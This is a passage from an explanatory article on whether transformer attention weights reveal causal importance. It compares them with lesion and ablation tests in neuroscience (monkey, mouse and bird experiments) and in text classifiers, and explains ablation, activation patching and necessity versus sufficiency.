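# Do attention weights show which parts of a transformer matter? Tests by lesion and perturbation

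## What attention weights record and what lesions test

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a language model uses it to predict the next token. This requires moving information between positions in the text, which is done by the part of the network called attention. For each position, attention assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to every token it can draw on, and those weights add up to 1. Anyone who can run the model can print the weights, and when words are shaded by weight, the darker ones appear to be those the model relied on more.

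Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* and suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret. They noted that many attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) seemed to follow the grammar and meaning of a sentence. According to Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, maps of attention weights then spread through the field as explanations, mostly without anyone stating the assumption behind them, until researchers started removing parts of models to test it.

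Attention weights record a single run of the model, whereas a lesion test compares that run with another in which something has been removed. Neuroscientists have used both methods, recording and lesioning, for much longer.

### Recording and silencing in the brain

To learn what a brain area does, neuroscientists usually start by recording from it during a task and looking for activity that rises and falls with the behaviour. In *Methods matter*, Bell and Bultitude (2018) treat this as groundwork, because showing that the area causes anything requires interfering with it and finding a change in behaviour. A surgeon can remove the tissue, or a toxin can kill the cells. Cooling or muscimol, a drug that reduces firing, can silence an area for a few hours, and light can silence it within milliseconds in animals with suitably modified neurons. Neuroscientists call the reversible methods inactivation,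 and people who study models call their version ablation. All of these are lesions in the broad sense, since the experimenter silences a unit and observes what changes.

Recordings alone would suggest that far too many brain regions matter. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) recorded from 621,733 neurons in 139 mice that turned a small wheel to move a picture across a screen. Activity in almost every part of the brain correlated with the coming movement, and they could decode the wheel's speed from 163 of 201 regions. They also cite earlier experiments in which silencing regions that looked central to a decision had little effect on the animal's behaviour.

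Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, both recorded and silenced cortical activity in mice doing one task. The mice saw striped patterns on a left and a right screen, turned a wheel to bring the higher-contrast one to the centre, and held still if no pattern appeared. Imaging showed activity related to the pattern in visual cortex and in one frontal area. Activity related to the coming movement covered the whole upper surface of the cortex and was strongest in the motor and touch areas. They then silenced 52 sites, one at a time, with a laser that switched on inhibitory neurons. Silencing visual cortex shifted choices away from the pattern on the opposite side by 35%, and silencing the frontal area shifted them by 22%. Silencing the primary motor area did not change how often the mice turned the wheel, but lowered their peak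 speed by about a fifth. Silencing a site biased choices more if the site responded more strongly to the pattern, but the strength of a site's movement signal did not predict how silencing it affected whether the mouse moved.

So the same recordings were a good guide for one kind of signal and a poor one for another, and the experimenters could not have told which was which from the recordings alone. Silencing also has a limit. Zatka-Haas and colleagues point out that because only one small site was silenced at a time, other areas may have compensated for the motor cortex.

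The same logic applies fairly directly to language models. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, damaged layers of a 13-billion-parameter model and gave it the picture-naming and sentence-completion tests that stroke patients take. They started from patients because brain imaging shows which regions are active during a task, while lesions show which ones the task requires.

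### One attention layer, step by step

Suppose a language model has read "The keys to the cabinet" and has to predict the next word. The verb should be "are" rather than "is" because it must agree with "keys", which comes three words before "cabinet".

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original transformer). Every layer reads the vector at each position, computes something from it and adds the result back to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum for all later layers to read, unless one of them cancels it.

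An attention layer contains several heads working side by side, eight in the original design. To update the position of "cabinet", one head does the following:

1. It multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve for matching. The value is what a position passes on.
2. It takes the dot product of the query at "cabinet" with the key of every token it may draw on, and divides by the square root of the key's length. The result is one score per token.
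3. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Tokens later in the text get a score of minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of exactly 0.
4. It multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds them up.
5. It multiplies the sum by an output matrix, the output projection, which restores the full length, and adds the result to the running sum at "cabinet".

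In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, the output of one head at position *i* is

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad v_j = W_V\, x_j$$

where *x<sub>j</sub>* is the running sum at position *j* as the layer finds it, *v<sub>j</sub>* is the value vector there, *A<sub>ij</sub>* is the attention weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, and *W<sub>V</sub>* and *W<sub>O</sub>* are the value and output matrices. After the attention layer a second kind of layer processes each position separately, and then the cycle repeats. At the top, the model converts the running sum at the last position into a logit for every possible next token, a score that it then turns into a probability.

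The original transformer paper describes stacking the outputs of a layer's heads and multiplying them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and adding the results. Each head's contribution is therefore a separate term in a sum, which is why it makes sense to remove one head. The experimenter has to remove it before this multiplication, because zeroing channels afterwards alters a mixture of all the heads (*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, 2026).

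The formula also has two separate parts. The queries and keys determine *A*, and so which positions a head draws on. The value and output matrices determine what information the head moves from those positions and what effect it has where it arrives. An attention map shows *A* but not the second part.

### Why a weight is still not an effect

Unlike a brain recording, an attention weight is part of the computation being studied. The model multiplies by it, so changing the weight also changes the head's output, except in special cases such as two tokens with identical value vectors. The fluorescence that Zatka-Haas and colleagues measured is a trace of neural activity, and editing the trace would have changed nothing in the mouse. To that extent, the case for calling attention weights causal is stronger than it is for any recording.

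But the claim covers only one step of a long calculation. Each weight multiplies a vector, and Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing. The weights also have to sum to 1 whether or not the text contains anything useful to the head, so a weight of 0.9 may mean only that the other tokens scored lower.

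The vector at one position can hold information about other words. In the first layer, the vector at "cabinet" represents that word and its place in the text. Ten layers later, in a sentence whose subject is "keys", earlier heads may have added the fact that the subject is plural. A head that attends to "cabinet" could then be picking up information about "keys", and a reader of the attention map would credit the wrong word. Later layers may also not use what the head adds to the running sum, may cancel it, or may already have the same information from another source.

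An attention weight comes from a single run of the model, so it doesn't measure an effect on the answer, which is a difference between two runs. Lesions measure causal importance, which is how much a particular behaviour changes under a particular intervention on a unit, so a claim of causal importance needs to specify both the behaviour and the intervention. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that results depend on what the experimenter substitutes for the missing activity, the metric, and the reference inputs, and that researchers often leave these choices implicit.

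### Three claims under one word

People may call a neuron or a brain area important, or, in a model, a token, a whole sentence, an attention head, or a single activation (one number inside the network). The word "important" also covers three quite different claims.

One claim is that a token mattered to an answer, for example that "keys" led the model to predict "are". To test this, researchers change "keys" to "key", or hide the word, and check whether the model still predicts "are". A second claim is that a head mattered to a task, such as getting verbs to agree with their subjects. To test this, researchers remove the head and measure performance over many sentences. Either claim can be true without the other. A head may matter to agreement in general but have no effect on a particular sentence, and a token may affect the answer through twenty heads, any one of which could be removed alone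 without a noticeable effect.

The third claim is about the world. Some biological models take genes as their tokens, and a researcher may read strong attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. Testing that claim requires switching off a gene in a cell, because no lesion to the model can settle it. If the model has learned only that the two genes tend to be active together, removing the head that links them may well ruin its predictions. That would show that the head is causally important to the model, even if neither gene affects the other.

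### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

If a hall has only one light bulb, removing it leaves the hall dark, so the bulb is necessary for light in the hall. Removing the fuse for the whole ground floor also darkens the hall, so the fuse is necessary too, but it lacks specificity because removing it also darkens the kitchen and stops the fridge. If the hall instead has a lamp with two bulbs, neither bulb is necessary, because the hall stays lit when either one is removed. Each bulb is still sufficient, because it can light the hall alone when the current is on.

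Sufficiency always leans on a background like that current. For a head, the background is the rest of the model.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) applies all three ideas to heads that fetch a fact from a record in the prompt. To test necessity, the experiment removes a head's output and checks whether the correct answer becomes less likely. To test sufficiency, it copies the head's output into a run with the same context but a question that does not call for that fact, and checks whether the fact becomes more likely. A head can pass both tests and still fail on specificity, for instance if it responds to any text with the right vocabulary, even when there is no record. These tests rank the heads without using attention weights.

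*Characterize Then Distill* (2026) quantifies the same ideas in a model that makes decisions from patients' notes. It defines the necessity of a set of heads as the share of the model's margin for its decision that disappears when those heads are removed. A value above 1 means that the decision flips. Some of the model's 1,600 heads will rank highest even if none is specific to the decision, so the study subtracts each head's importance at unrelated points from its importance at the decision, leaving only the part specific to the decision.

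A brain area that fails a necessity test is dispensable under the conditions of that experiment, but perhaps not under others. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* discusses the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Several studies had argued that animals do not need it to retrieve a memory, and on that evidence alone researchers might never have tested whether activating it could bring a memory back.

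### Ways of removing a unit

Silencing a head means replacing its output with something else. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over many inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) takes this average over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text, and also tests a constant tuned by optimisation. Resample ablation uses the head's output on another input, picked at random.

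*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If all the inputs are English sentences about landmarks, these methods remove the identity of the landmark but keep the information that the text is in English. Zero ablation removes both, and it can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

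Replacing a head's output with its mean also differs from replacing it with a resampled output. Suppose a head outputs +1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one, and the two are equally common. The mean is 0, a value the head never produces. Resampling gives later layers a real +1 or −1, which is wrong half of the time, and the experimenter averages the effects. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) favours resampling because every replacement is an activation that occurs naturally.

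In activation patching, the experimenter deliberately chooses what replaces a component's output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while overwriting one component's output with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the one for "Rome" falls, that component carries information about which landmark it is. Patching a component that registers only that the sentence is in English, or that it states where something is, does not affect the result, because that information is the same in both prompts.

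Patching works in two directions, which can give different answers. Both use a prompt on which the model shows the behaviour and an altered prompt on which it does not. Copying activations from the altered run into the normal one shows what is necessary for the behaviour, while copying from the normal run into the altered one shows what is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two small circuits. In the first, the output needs both A and B, so breaking either one stops the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. In the second, either A or B is enough, so restoring one brings the behaviour back, but breaking only one has no effect. The second case occurs in real models, where a backup head may take over when an experimenter removes the usual one. This effect, called compensation, makes the removed head look less important than it was.

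Removing a token, blocking attention to it and removing a head are different operations, even when all three are used to test the link between "cabinet" and "keys".

Deleting "keys" from the text removes it from every head in every layer, but it also shifts the later words forward and leaves the ungrammatical "The to the cabinet". Blocking attention leaves the text unchanged. The experimenter sets the score for "keys" to minus infinity before the softmax, as is done to hide later tokens, and its weight becomes 0. The other weights then grow so that they still sum to 1. In the earlier example, blocking the top token raises the weights of 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.73 and 0.27. The head therefore draws more heavily on the other tokens, and information about "keys" can still arrive through another head or from a position that picked it up earlier. Removing the head cuts off whatever it was bringing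 from all tokens, including "keys".

A lesion can disrupt only a head's choice of positions and leave the rest of the head in place. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) does this in two small language models, Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M, by setting a head's query and key matrices to zero. Bias terms aside, every token then gets the same score, so the head still passes on value vectors but weights them all equally. If performance falls, the selection mattered. This test is closer to what attention maps are taken to show than removing the whole head is.

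### Four possible results

A unit's attention weight can be high or low, and the effect of lesioning it can be large or small, which gives four combinations. "High" and "low" are relative to comparable units in the same model. "Large" and "small" refer to one stated behaviour under one stated lesion, so a unit can change cells when the task or the kind of ablation changes. The mouse experiment fits the same scheme, with recorded activity in place of attention. Visual cortex belongs in the top left cell, and the motor area belongs in the top right for the decision to move.

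| | Large lesion effect | Small lesion effect |
|---|---|---|
| **High attention** | The weight pointed to something the behaviour depends on. | The unit passes on little, later layers make no use of it, or another unit takes over once it is gone. |
| **Low attention** | The weight missed a unit that matters, perhaps because a small share of a long vector was enough or the information took another route. The lesion may also have done damage of its own. | Neither measure finds a role. The unit may still matter to another task, or have a backup. |

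## Monkey neurons that track a decision

One experiment on monkeys found examples of both mismatches in this table. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from two areas of the cortex while monkeys judged which way a pattern was moving, then silenced each area in turn. Neurons in one area predicted the animals' choices well, but silencing them left the judgements intact. Silencing the other area severely impaired the judgements, even though its neurons predicted choices only weakly. Later work has disputed one of these two findings.

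### The task and the two areas

The two monkeys kept their eyes on a central point while a patch of 19 small striped discs appeared for about a second. In some discs the stripes drifted, all in the same direction, and in the others they only flickered. The task was harder when fewer discs had drifting stripes. Each monkey then looked at one of two targets to report the direction, and got a drink if it was right.

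Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to visual motion. Each one covers one region of the visual field and responds most strongly to one direction. Many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), in the parietal cortex, fire while an animal prepares to look at a particular place. Katz and colleagues put the moving patch in the region that their MT neurons covered, and one of the two targets in the region that their LIP neurons covered.

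MT neurons raised their firing sharply when the motion began and held it at a level that depended on the motion's strength and direction. The firing of LIP neurons changed more slowly. It rose when the motion favoured the target in their region and fell when it favoured the other target, and it changed faster when the motion was stronger, as a running total of evidence would. Neuroscientists had used such recordings to build a model in which LIP either adds up the motion signals from MT or reflects a sum computed elsewhere.

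### Choice probability

Firing that follows the stimulus will also tend to follow the choice, since the choice depends on the stimulus too. Experimenters remove that link by holding the stimulus fixed. Katz and colleagues used trials that repeated exactly the same sequence of motion, drawn so as to favour neither direction on average. The monkey still picked one target on some of these trials and the other target on the rest, and the neuron's firing varied as well. Choice probability measures how well the two kinds of variation match:

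$$\mathrm{CP} = P(r_{+} > r_{-})$$

Here *r<sub>+</sub>* is the number of spikes on a random trial that ended in the choice the neuron prefers, and *r<sub>−</sub>* is the number on a random trial that ended in the other. A value of 0.5 means firing and choice are unrelated, and a value of 1 means the neuron always fired more before its preferred choice. For example, a neuron might fire 12, 15 and 18 spikes on three trials that ended in its preferred choice, and 10, 13 and 16 on three that ended in the other. The preferred-choice trial has the higher count in 6 of the 9 possible pairs, so the choice probability is 0.67.

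The mean was 0.54 across 90 MT neurons and 0.70 across 96 LIP neurons, both reliably above chance. By this measure, LIP would appear to matter more than MT.

### Silencing MT and LIP

The experimenters infused muscimol at the sites that had yielded the most neurons with typical MT or LIP responses. They lowered an array of electrodes at least a millimetre away to check that the neurons there fell silent, and estimated that the silence reached about 2.5 millimetres in every direction. Then they plotted how often the monkey chose one target at each strength of motion and fitted the curve

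$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (x - \alpha)}}$$

where *x* is the strength of motion towards that target. The slope *β* measures sensitivity: a monkey that cannot see the motion has a flat curve. The midpoint *α* measures bias, because a monkey that favours one side has a curve shifted sideways.

Silencing MT reduced sensitivity by 68.5% across six sessions. Sensitivity fell by 3.7% across 21 sessions with LIP silenced, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, and the midpoint did not shift.

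Silencing LIP could change how a monkey judges motion without changing its overall accuracy. If LIP held the running total of evidence, for instance, silencing it might make the monkey lose early evidence and depend on the last moments of motion. Katz and colleagues built the stimulus from seven short pulses of varying strength, so they could estimate how much each pulse influenced the choice. Silencing LIP did not shift the monkeys' reliance towards early or late pulses, while silencing MT reduced the influence of all seven about equally.

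### Checking that the drug did what it should

Besides the drug, a muscimol session involves a tube in the brain, a volume of fluid and a delay. To control for these, the experimenters ran saline infusions, and also sham sessions in which the pump ran with no syringe attached. Performance changed about as little in these sessions as it did when they silenced LIP.

The monkeys' poor performance after the MT lesion might have come from drowsiness or confusion. In three sessions the experimenters moved the patch to a part of the visual field whose MT neurons were still working, and performance returned to normal. The monkeys could evidently still judge and report motion there, so the deficit was specific to the part of the visual field affected by the lesion.

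After a null result, experimenters need to check instead that the lesion could change something. Katz and colleagues did this with a free-choice task. Two targets flashed for a fifth of a second, and after a wait the monkey looked at the remembered location of either one. With LIP silenced in one hemisphere, the monkeys chose the target on the opposite side less often, by 8.88% on average over 34 sessions, and their eye movements to that side landed slightly further from the target. So the drug had reached neurons that influence behaviour, although not the judgement of motion. According to *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions*, inactivating rat parietal neurons whose activity correlated with decisions also changed free choices but not perceptual judgements.

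The remaining possibility was compensation. The LIP of the other hemisphere might have taken over, so in six further sessions the experimenters placed both targets on the side that the silenced LIP covered. They also looked for a deficit that faded within a session or from one session to the next, and on 13 days they tested the monkeys while still infusing the drug. They found no sign of compensation in any of these tests. They proposed that LIP's decision signals might arrive as feedback from other areas or develop through long training, but acknowledged that other areas might do the same work in parallel and make LIP unnecessary.

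### A larger lesion and a short-lived effect

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues suspected that the earlier lesions had covered only a fraction of the relevant neurons. They mapped these neurons in four monkeys and found them spread over 6 to 10 millimetres from front to back. They then silenced about 1.5 times the volume that Katz's group had. Three monkeys received muscimol. In the fourth, a virus had given the neurons a receptor that let a different drug quiet them. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two flashes had come first.

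In the first 100 trials after inactivation, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere less often than before. In the sessions with a clear bias, they were right on only about 60% of trials when the correct target was on that side, compared with 80% to 100% when it was on the other side. The bias then shrank over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by trial 500, although the electrodes showed that the neurons stayed silent for the whole session. In the three monkeys given muscimol, the initial bias also weakened from one session to the next.

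The fading alone does not explain why the 2016 experiment found nothing. Its median session lasted 409 trials, so a bias of this size should have shown up in the averages, and certainly in the experimenters' running score. The size of the lesion must explain much of the result. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that a smaller lesion has a weaker effect, and that neurons around its edge compensate for it faster. They add that the drifting discs may have been conspicuous enough for the monkeys to judge without adding up evidence over time, which would have left little reason to expect a role for LIP. Katz and colleagues had found no relation between dose and effect, but their doses were all high.

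The two groups also differ over what kind of deficit to expect. The larger lesions produced a consistent bias but only an inconsistent loss of sensitivity. Jeurissen and colleagues argue that losing LIP in one hemisphere should have this effect, because LIP in the other hemisphere still carries the evidence for and against both options. Their result therefore restores the case that LIP plays a causal role in the choice, but it does not show that the monkeys need LIP to see which way the dots are moving.

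### Why a null result does not prove irrelevance

A brain area can contribute to a behaviour that survives its removal. Bell and Bultitude describe an example from eye movements. Electrical stimulation of either the frontal eye field, in the cortex, or the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, makes a monkey's eyes jump, and both areas connect directly to the circuits that drive the eyes. If a surgeon permanently removes one of them, the monkey has trouble moving its eyes for a while, then recovers as the other area gradually compensates. If the surgeon removes both, the trouble persists. An experimenter who removed one area at a time and tested the monkeys after they had recovered would wrongly conclude that neither area matters.

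The extent of a lesion also affects the result. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, points out that a spared portion of an area can be enough to support the behaviour, so an incomplete lesion makes the area look less important than it is. Silencing tissue beyond the area's border makes it look more important than it is. No drug stops exactly at the edge of an area, so experimenters have to choose which error to risk.

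Even a complete lesion tests only the role that the task uses. Katz and colleagues had silenced LIP neurons that covered a target, and noted that nobody had yet silenced those covering the moving pattern. In 2019, Yang Zhou and David Freedman separated the decision about what an animal is looking at from the decision about where to move. In their abstract, quoted in Neuroscience News' *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions*, they report that inactivating the posterior parietal cortex, which contains LIP, affected both decisions but impaired the evaluation of the stimulus more.

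Recordings support the same conclusion. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* (2025) reviews experiments in which LIP neurons encoded the decision before the monkey could predict which movement it would have to make. This would not be expected of neurons that only prepare eye movements. The 2016 null result still holds for the experimental setup that produced it, but it does not extend to everything LIP does with a visual stimulus.

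### Damage at a distance

Temporarily silencing an area can also make it look more important than it is. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, each using its own well-practised sequence of paw movements. Muscimol in the motor cortex severely disrupted the sequence. Yet rats whose motor cortex had been permanently destroyed performed normally when they next had access to the lever, 5 to 10 days later, with no practice in between. One rat that underwent both procedures failed badly under a small dose of muscimol, but ten days after the permanent lesion it pressed the lever as well as before.

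The group traced the cause in zebra finches. A small area called Nif excites another, HVC, which researchers believe generates the timing of the bird's song. After the group injected muscimol into Nif, the birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs were variable and unstructured, much like those of birds that have lost HVC. The same dose injected just above Nif, nearer to HVC, did not disrupt their song, so leakage into HVC does not explain the effect. Two days after Nif was permanently destroyed, birds sang their normal song.

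Otchy and colleagues then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on the same side of the brain. In the four birds that lost most of Nif, HVC activity dropped at once and its pattern during singing changed. Both recovered over the following days, along with the song. In a simulation, HVC neurons that had lost their input from Nif often failed to reach the threshold for firing, and the chain of activity that carries the song slowed down or broke off. Real birds also sang more slowly and cut their songs short just after the lesion. Once the model neurons adjusted their own excitability, the chain ran to the end again.

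Neurologists call such temporary effects of local damage on distant areas diaschisis. Otchy and colleagues call an area's role permissive if other circuits cannot work without its activity but get no essential information from it, and instructive if it supplies such information. Nif is permissive for a song the bird already knows. Researchers cannot tell the two roles apart with a sudden lesion, because the behaviour fails in both cases.

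In the monkey experiments too, a deficit that fades while the area stays silent is ambiguous. Other areas may have taken over its work, or the area may never have done that work and neighbouring areas may have recovered from the disruption caused by silencing it. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes the same ambiguity for permanent lesions.

Two details favour compensation in the case of LIP. At the end of their sessions, Jeurissen and colleagues offered two of the monkeys a treat on each side, and both still strongly preferred the one on the unaffected side, so whatever had restored their decisions in the task had not restored their behaviour in general. The initial bias also weakened over sessions held on different days, which looks more like learning than like neurons regaining their balance. Neither detail is conclusive. A more direct test would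 keep a monkey idle after the infusion for as long as 500 trials normally take before starting the task. If the bias had already gone, practice could not have removed it.

The MT result is better supported. If silencing one patch of MT had disrupted later areas generally, the monkeys should have done worse wherever the motion appeared, and they did not.

### Shared noise in the judgement of heading

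A second pair of areas shows the same mismatch. A monkey sits on a moving platform, or watches a pattern that simulates movement, and reports whether it is heading left or right of straight ahead. Neurons in the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd) and the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) both respond to heading. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues compared the two areas in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* (2018). They used choice correlation, which is the correlation between a neuron's response and the animal's estimate of its heading when the true heading is fixed. This measure is closely related to choice probability.

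Choice correlations were higher in VIP than in MSTd, although single neurons in the two areas were about equally sensitive to heading. But inactivating MSTd made the monkeys' judgements less precise, while inactivating VIP did not. The recordings and the VIP inactivations came from different animals, so the researchers repeated the inactivations at VIP sites where they had already found neurons with high choice correlations. Again, the judgements did not become less precise.

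Tests of sufficiency agree with the lesion results. *Vestibular System and Self-Motion*, a 2018 review, reports that weak electrical currents in MSTd shifted the monkeys' judgements of heading, but currents in VIP did not. VIP's role is still unsettled, however, as *A Causal Role of Area hMST for Self-Motion Perception in Humans* cites one earlier study in favour of a causal role and a later one against it.

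Noise that neurons share can produce this pattern. Suppose the brain estimates heading as a weighted sum of the responses *r<sub>j</sub>* of many neurons, with weights *w<sub>j</sub>*. The choice correlation of neuron *k* is then

$$C_k = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_k, r_j)}{\sigma_k\, \sigma_{\hat{s}}}$$

where *σ<sub>k</sub>* is the spread of the neuron's own responses and the other *σ* is the spread of the estimate. The neuron's own weight appears in only one term of the sum. A neuron with a weight of zero can still have a high choice correlation if its activity rises and falls with that of neurons whose weights are not zero.

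A neuron that does not contribute to a decision can correlate with it more strongly than the neurons that do. Suppose the decision is the average of many MSTd neurons, which share a fluctuation with a variance of 1 and each have private noise with a variance of 9. Averaging cancels the private noise but keeps the shared fluctuation, so each MSTd neuron correlates with the decision at 1/√10, or 0.32. A VIP neuron that does not contribute to the decision, but has the same shared fluctuation and private noise with a variance of only 1, correlates with it at 1/√2, or 0.71.

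Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues fitted two versions of this idea to the data. In one, the brain gives MSTd about 14 times as much weight as VIP, so removing VIP changes little. VIP neurons still predict the choice, mainly because they share noise with MSTd.

In the other version, the noise in the two areas is independent and the brain relies on VIP too much. It estimates heading by combining one estimate from each area, with weights of about 0.44 for MSTd and 0.56 for VIP. The fitted noise variances are 15 and 45, so the combined estimate has a variance of 0.44² × 15 + 0.56² × 45, or about 17. Silencing VIP shifts all the weight to MSTd and lowers the variance only slightly, to 15. Silencing MSTd raises it to 45. In this version VIP has a large influence on every decision, but silencing it has no visible effect, even if no other area takes over its role, because the monkey loses VIP's noise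 along with its information.

The group considers it much more likely that the brain nearly ignores VIP. In that case the monkeys use around 80% of the information available in the two areas. If the brain instead relied on VIP too much, they would waste more than 99% of the information in a thousand neurons, which is hard to reconcile with their performance levelling off after a few weeks of training. The two accounts also lead to different predictions about inactivating VIP. If the brain relies on VIP too much, a partial inactivation should improve the monkeys' judgements, and a complete one should roughly double the choice correlations in MSTd. If it nearly ignores VIP, neither the judgements nor the correlations should change much. These conclusions depend on noise correlations between the areas that nobody had measured, and on a model with only two areas. The model overestimates the harm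 from losing MSTd, so a third area may also contribute.

### Choice signals that outlast the neurons' output

More recently, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) looked for causal and non-causal signals at the same site. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, they reanalysed experiments on four monkeys. Two monkeys had judged moving dots during recordings from MT, and two had matched shapes during recordings from V4, a visual area that responds to form. Muscimol impaired performance in both tasks.

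The analysis used local field potentials, the voltage fluctuations an electrode picks up from nearby neurons. Unlike spikes, these fluctuations partly reflect the input an area receives, and they persist in weakened form when muscimol stops the neurons from firing. Hou and colleagues could therefore compute choice probability at a site that had stopped sending signals to the rest of the brain.

Before inactivation, the strength of the fast fluctuations, between 70 and 150 cycles per second, predicted the monkeys' choices with a mean choice probability of 0.521. With the neurons silenced, this fell to 0.501, which is chance. The value for the slower fluctuations, between 30 and 70 cycles per second, barely changed, from 0.526 to 0.521. These values are small, but the slower signal still predicted the choice when the neurons at the site could no longer influence that choice. The signal must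 therefore have come from elsewhere, either as feedback from areas involved in the decision or as noise shared with other visual areas.

The loss of the fast signal is weaker evidence. Hou and colleagues consider it consistent with a causal role, and the drop in performance supports that interpretation. But fast fluctuations closely track local spiking, so a drug that stops the spikes could remove this signal even if the decision didn't depend on it.

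Timing did not separate the signals either. Both emerged roughly 100 milliseconds after the stimulus, with no reliable difference, although a causal signal might be expected to appear before feedback from a decision. Hou and colleagues conclude that choice probability alone cannot predict an area's causal influence, which also depends on the task, the stimuli and how the animals were trained. Even silencing MT, which reduced the motion sensitivity of Katz's monkeys by two thirds, had little or no effect in some other experiments.

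## Words a text classifier attends to

Language researchers had a similar dispute in 2019 about models that sort texts into classes. Two groups altered the attention weights in trained classifiers and found that the answers often stayed the same. A third group replied that this did not discredit the weights. Most of the models were not transformers.

A typical classifier in this work used a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and updates a running state. One network reads forwards and another backwards. Joining their states gives each position *t* a vector *h<sub>t</sub>* that can hold information from the whole text. A single attention layer then gives each position a weight *α<sub>t</sub>* and adds up the weighted vectors, and a final layer turns the sum into an answer:

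$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here *θ* stands for the final layer's learned parameters, and *σ* converts its score into a probability. Attention ought to be easier to interpret in this classifier than in a transformer, because there is only one set of attention weights and one step between them and the answer.

### Comparing weights with the effect of removing words

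In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They trained classifiers on film reviews, news articles, newsgroup posts, tweets about drug side effects, and hospital discharge summaries. The classifiers for discharge summaries had to recognise diabetes or tell chronic from acute anaemia. Jain and Wallace also trained models to answer questions and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

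For each text, they ranked the words by attention and compared this ranking with two others. The first ranked words by how far the output moved when each was deleted in turn. The second used the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when a word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

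In the recurrent classifiers, the average tau between attention and deletion ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the dataset and class. Between attention and gradients, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. A tau of 0.4 means that two rankings agree on 70% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Long texts lower tau because they contain many irrelevant words whose order is mostly noise, but this should also affect gradients and deletion, whose tau with each other was generally higher by 0.2 or more. When Jain and Wallace trained classifiers that processed each word separately before the attention layer, attention agreed with gradients much better, with a tau of 0.65 to 0.81. They suspected that the recurrent network reduced the agreement by spreading each word's information over many positions.

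They then changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. For each text, they shuffled the weights among the positions 100 times and took the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the model attended heavily to the word "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. For the same review, they found a set that put most of the weight on "was".

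They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts the search came close to the maximum. The main exception was summaries of patients whom the model classed as diabetic. A few words usually settle that diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

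### Zeroing weights until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that a weight reflects how much the vector at its position matters to the final layer. They did not examine how weights relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the final layer again. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum of the vectors would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never happened in training. Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews.

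Some of these models applied their last attention layer to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per text. In 8% to 12% of the test texts, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision while removing a random other sentence did not. The reverse happened in under 3%. The weights were therefore somewhat informative about importance, but in 84% to 90% of texts neither removal changed the decision.

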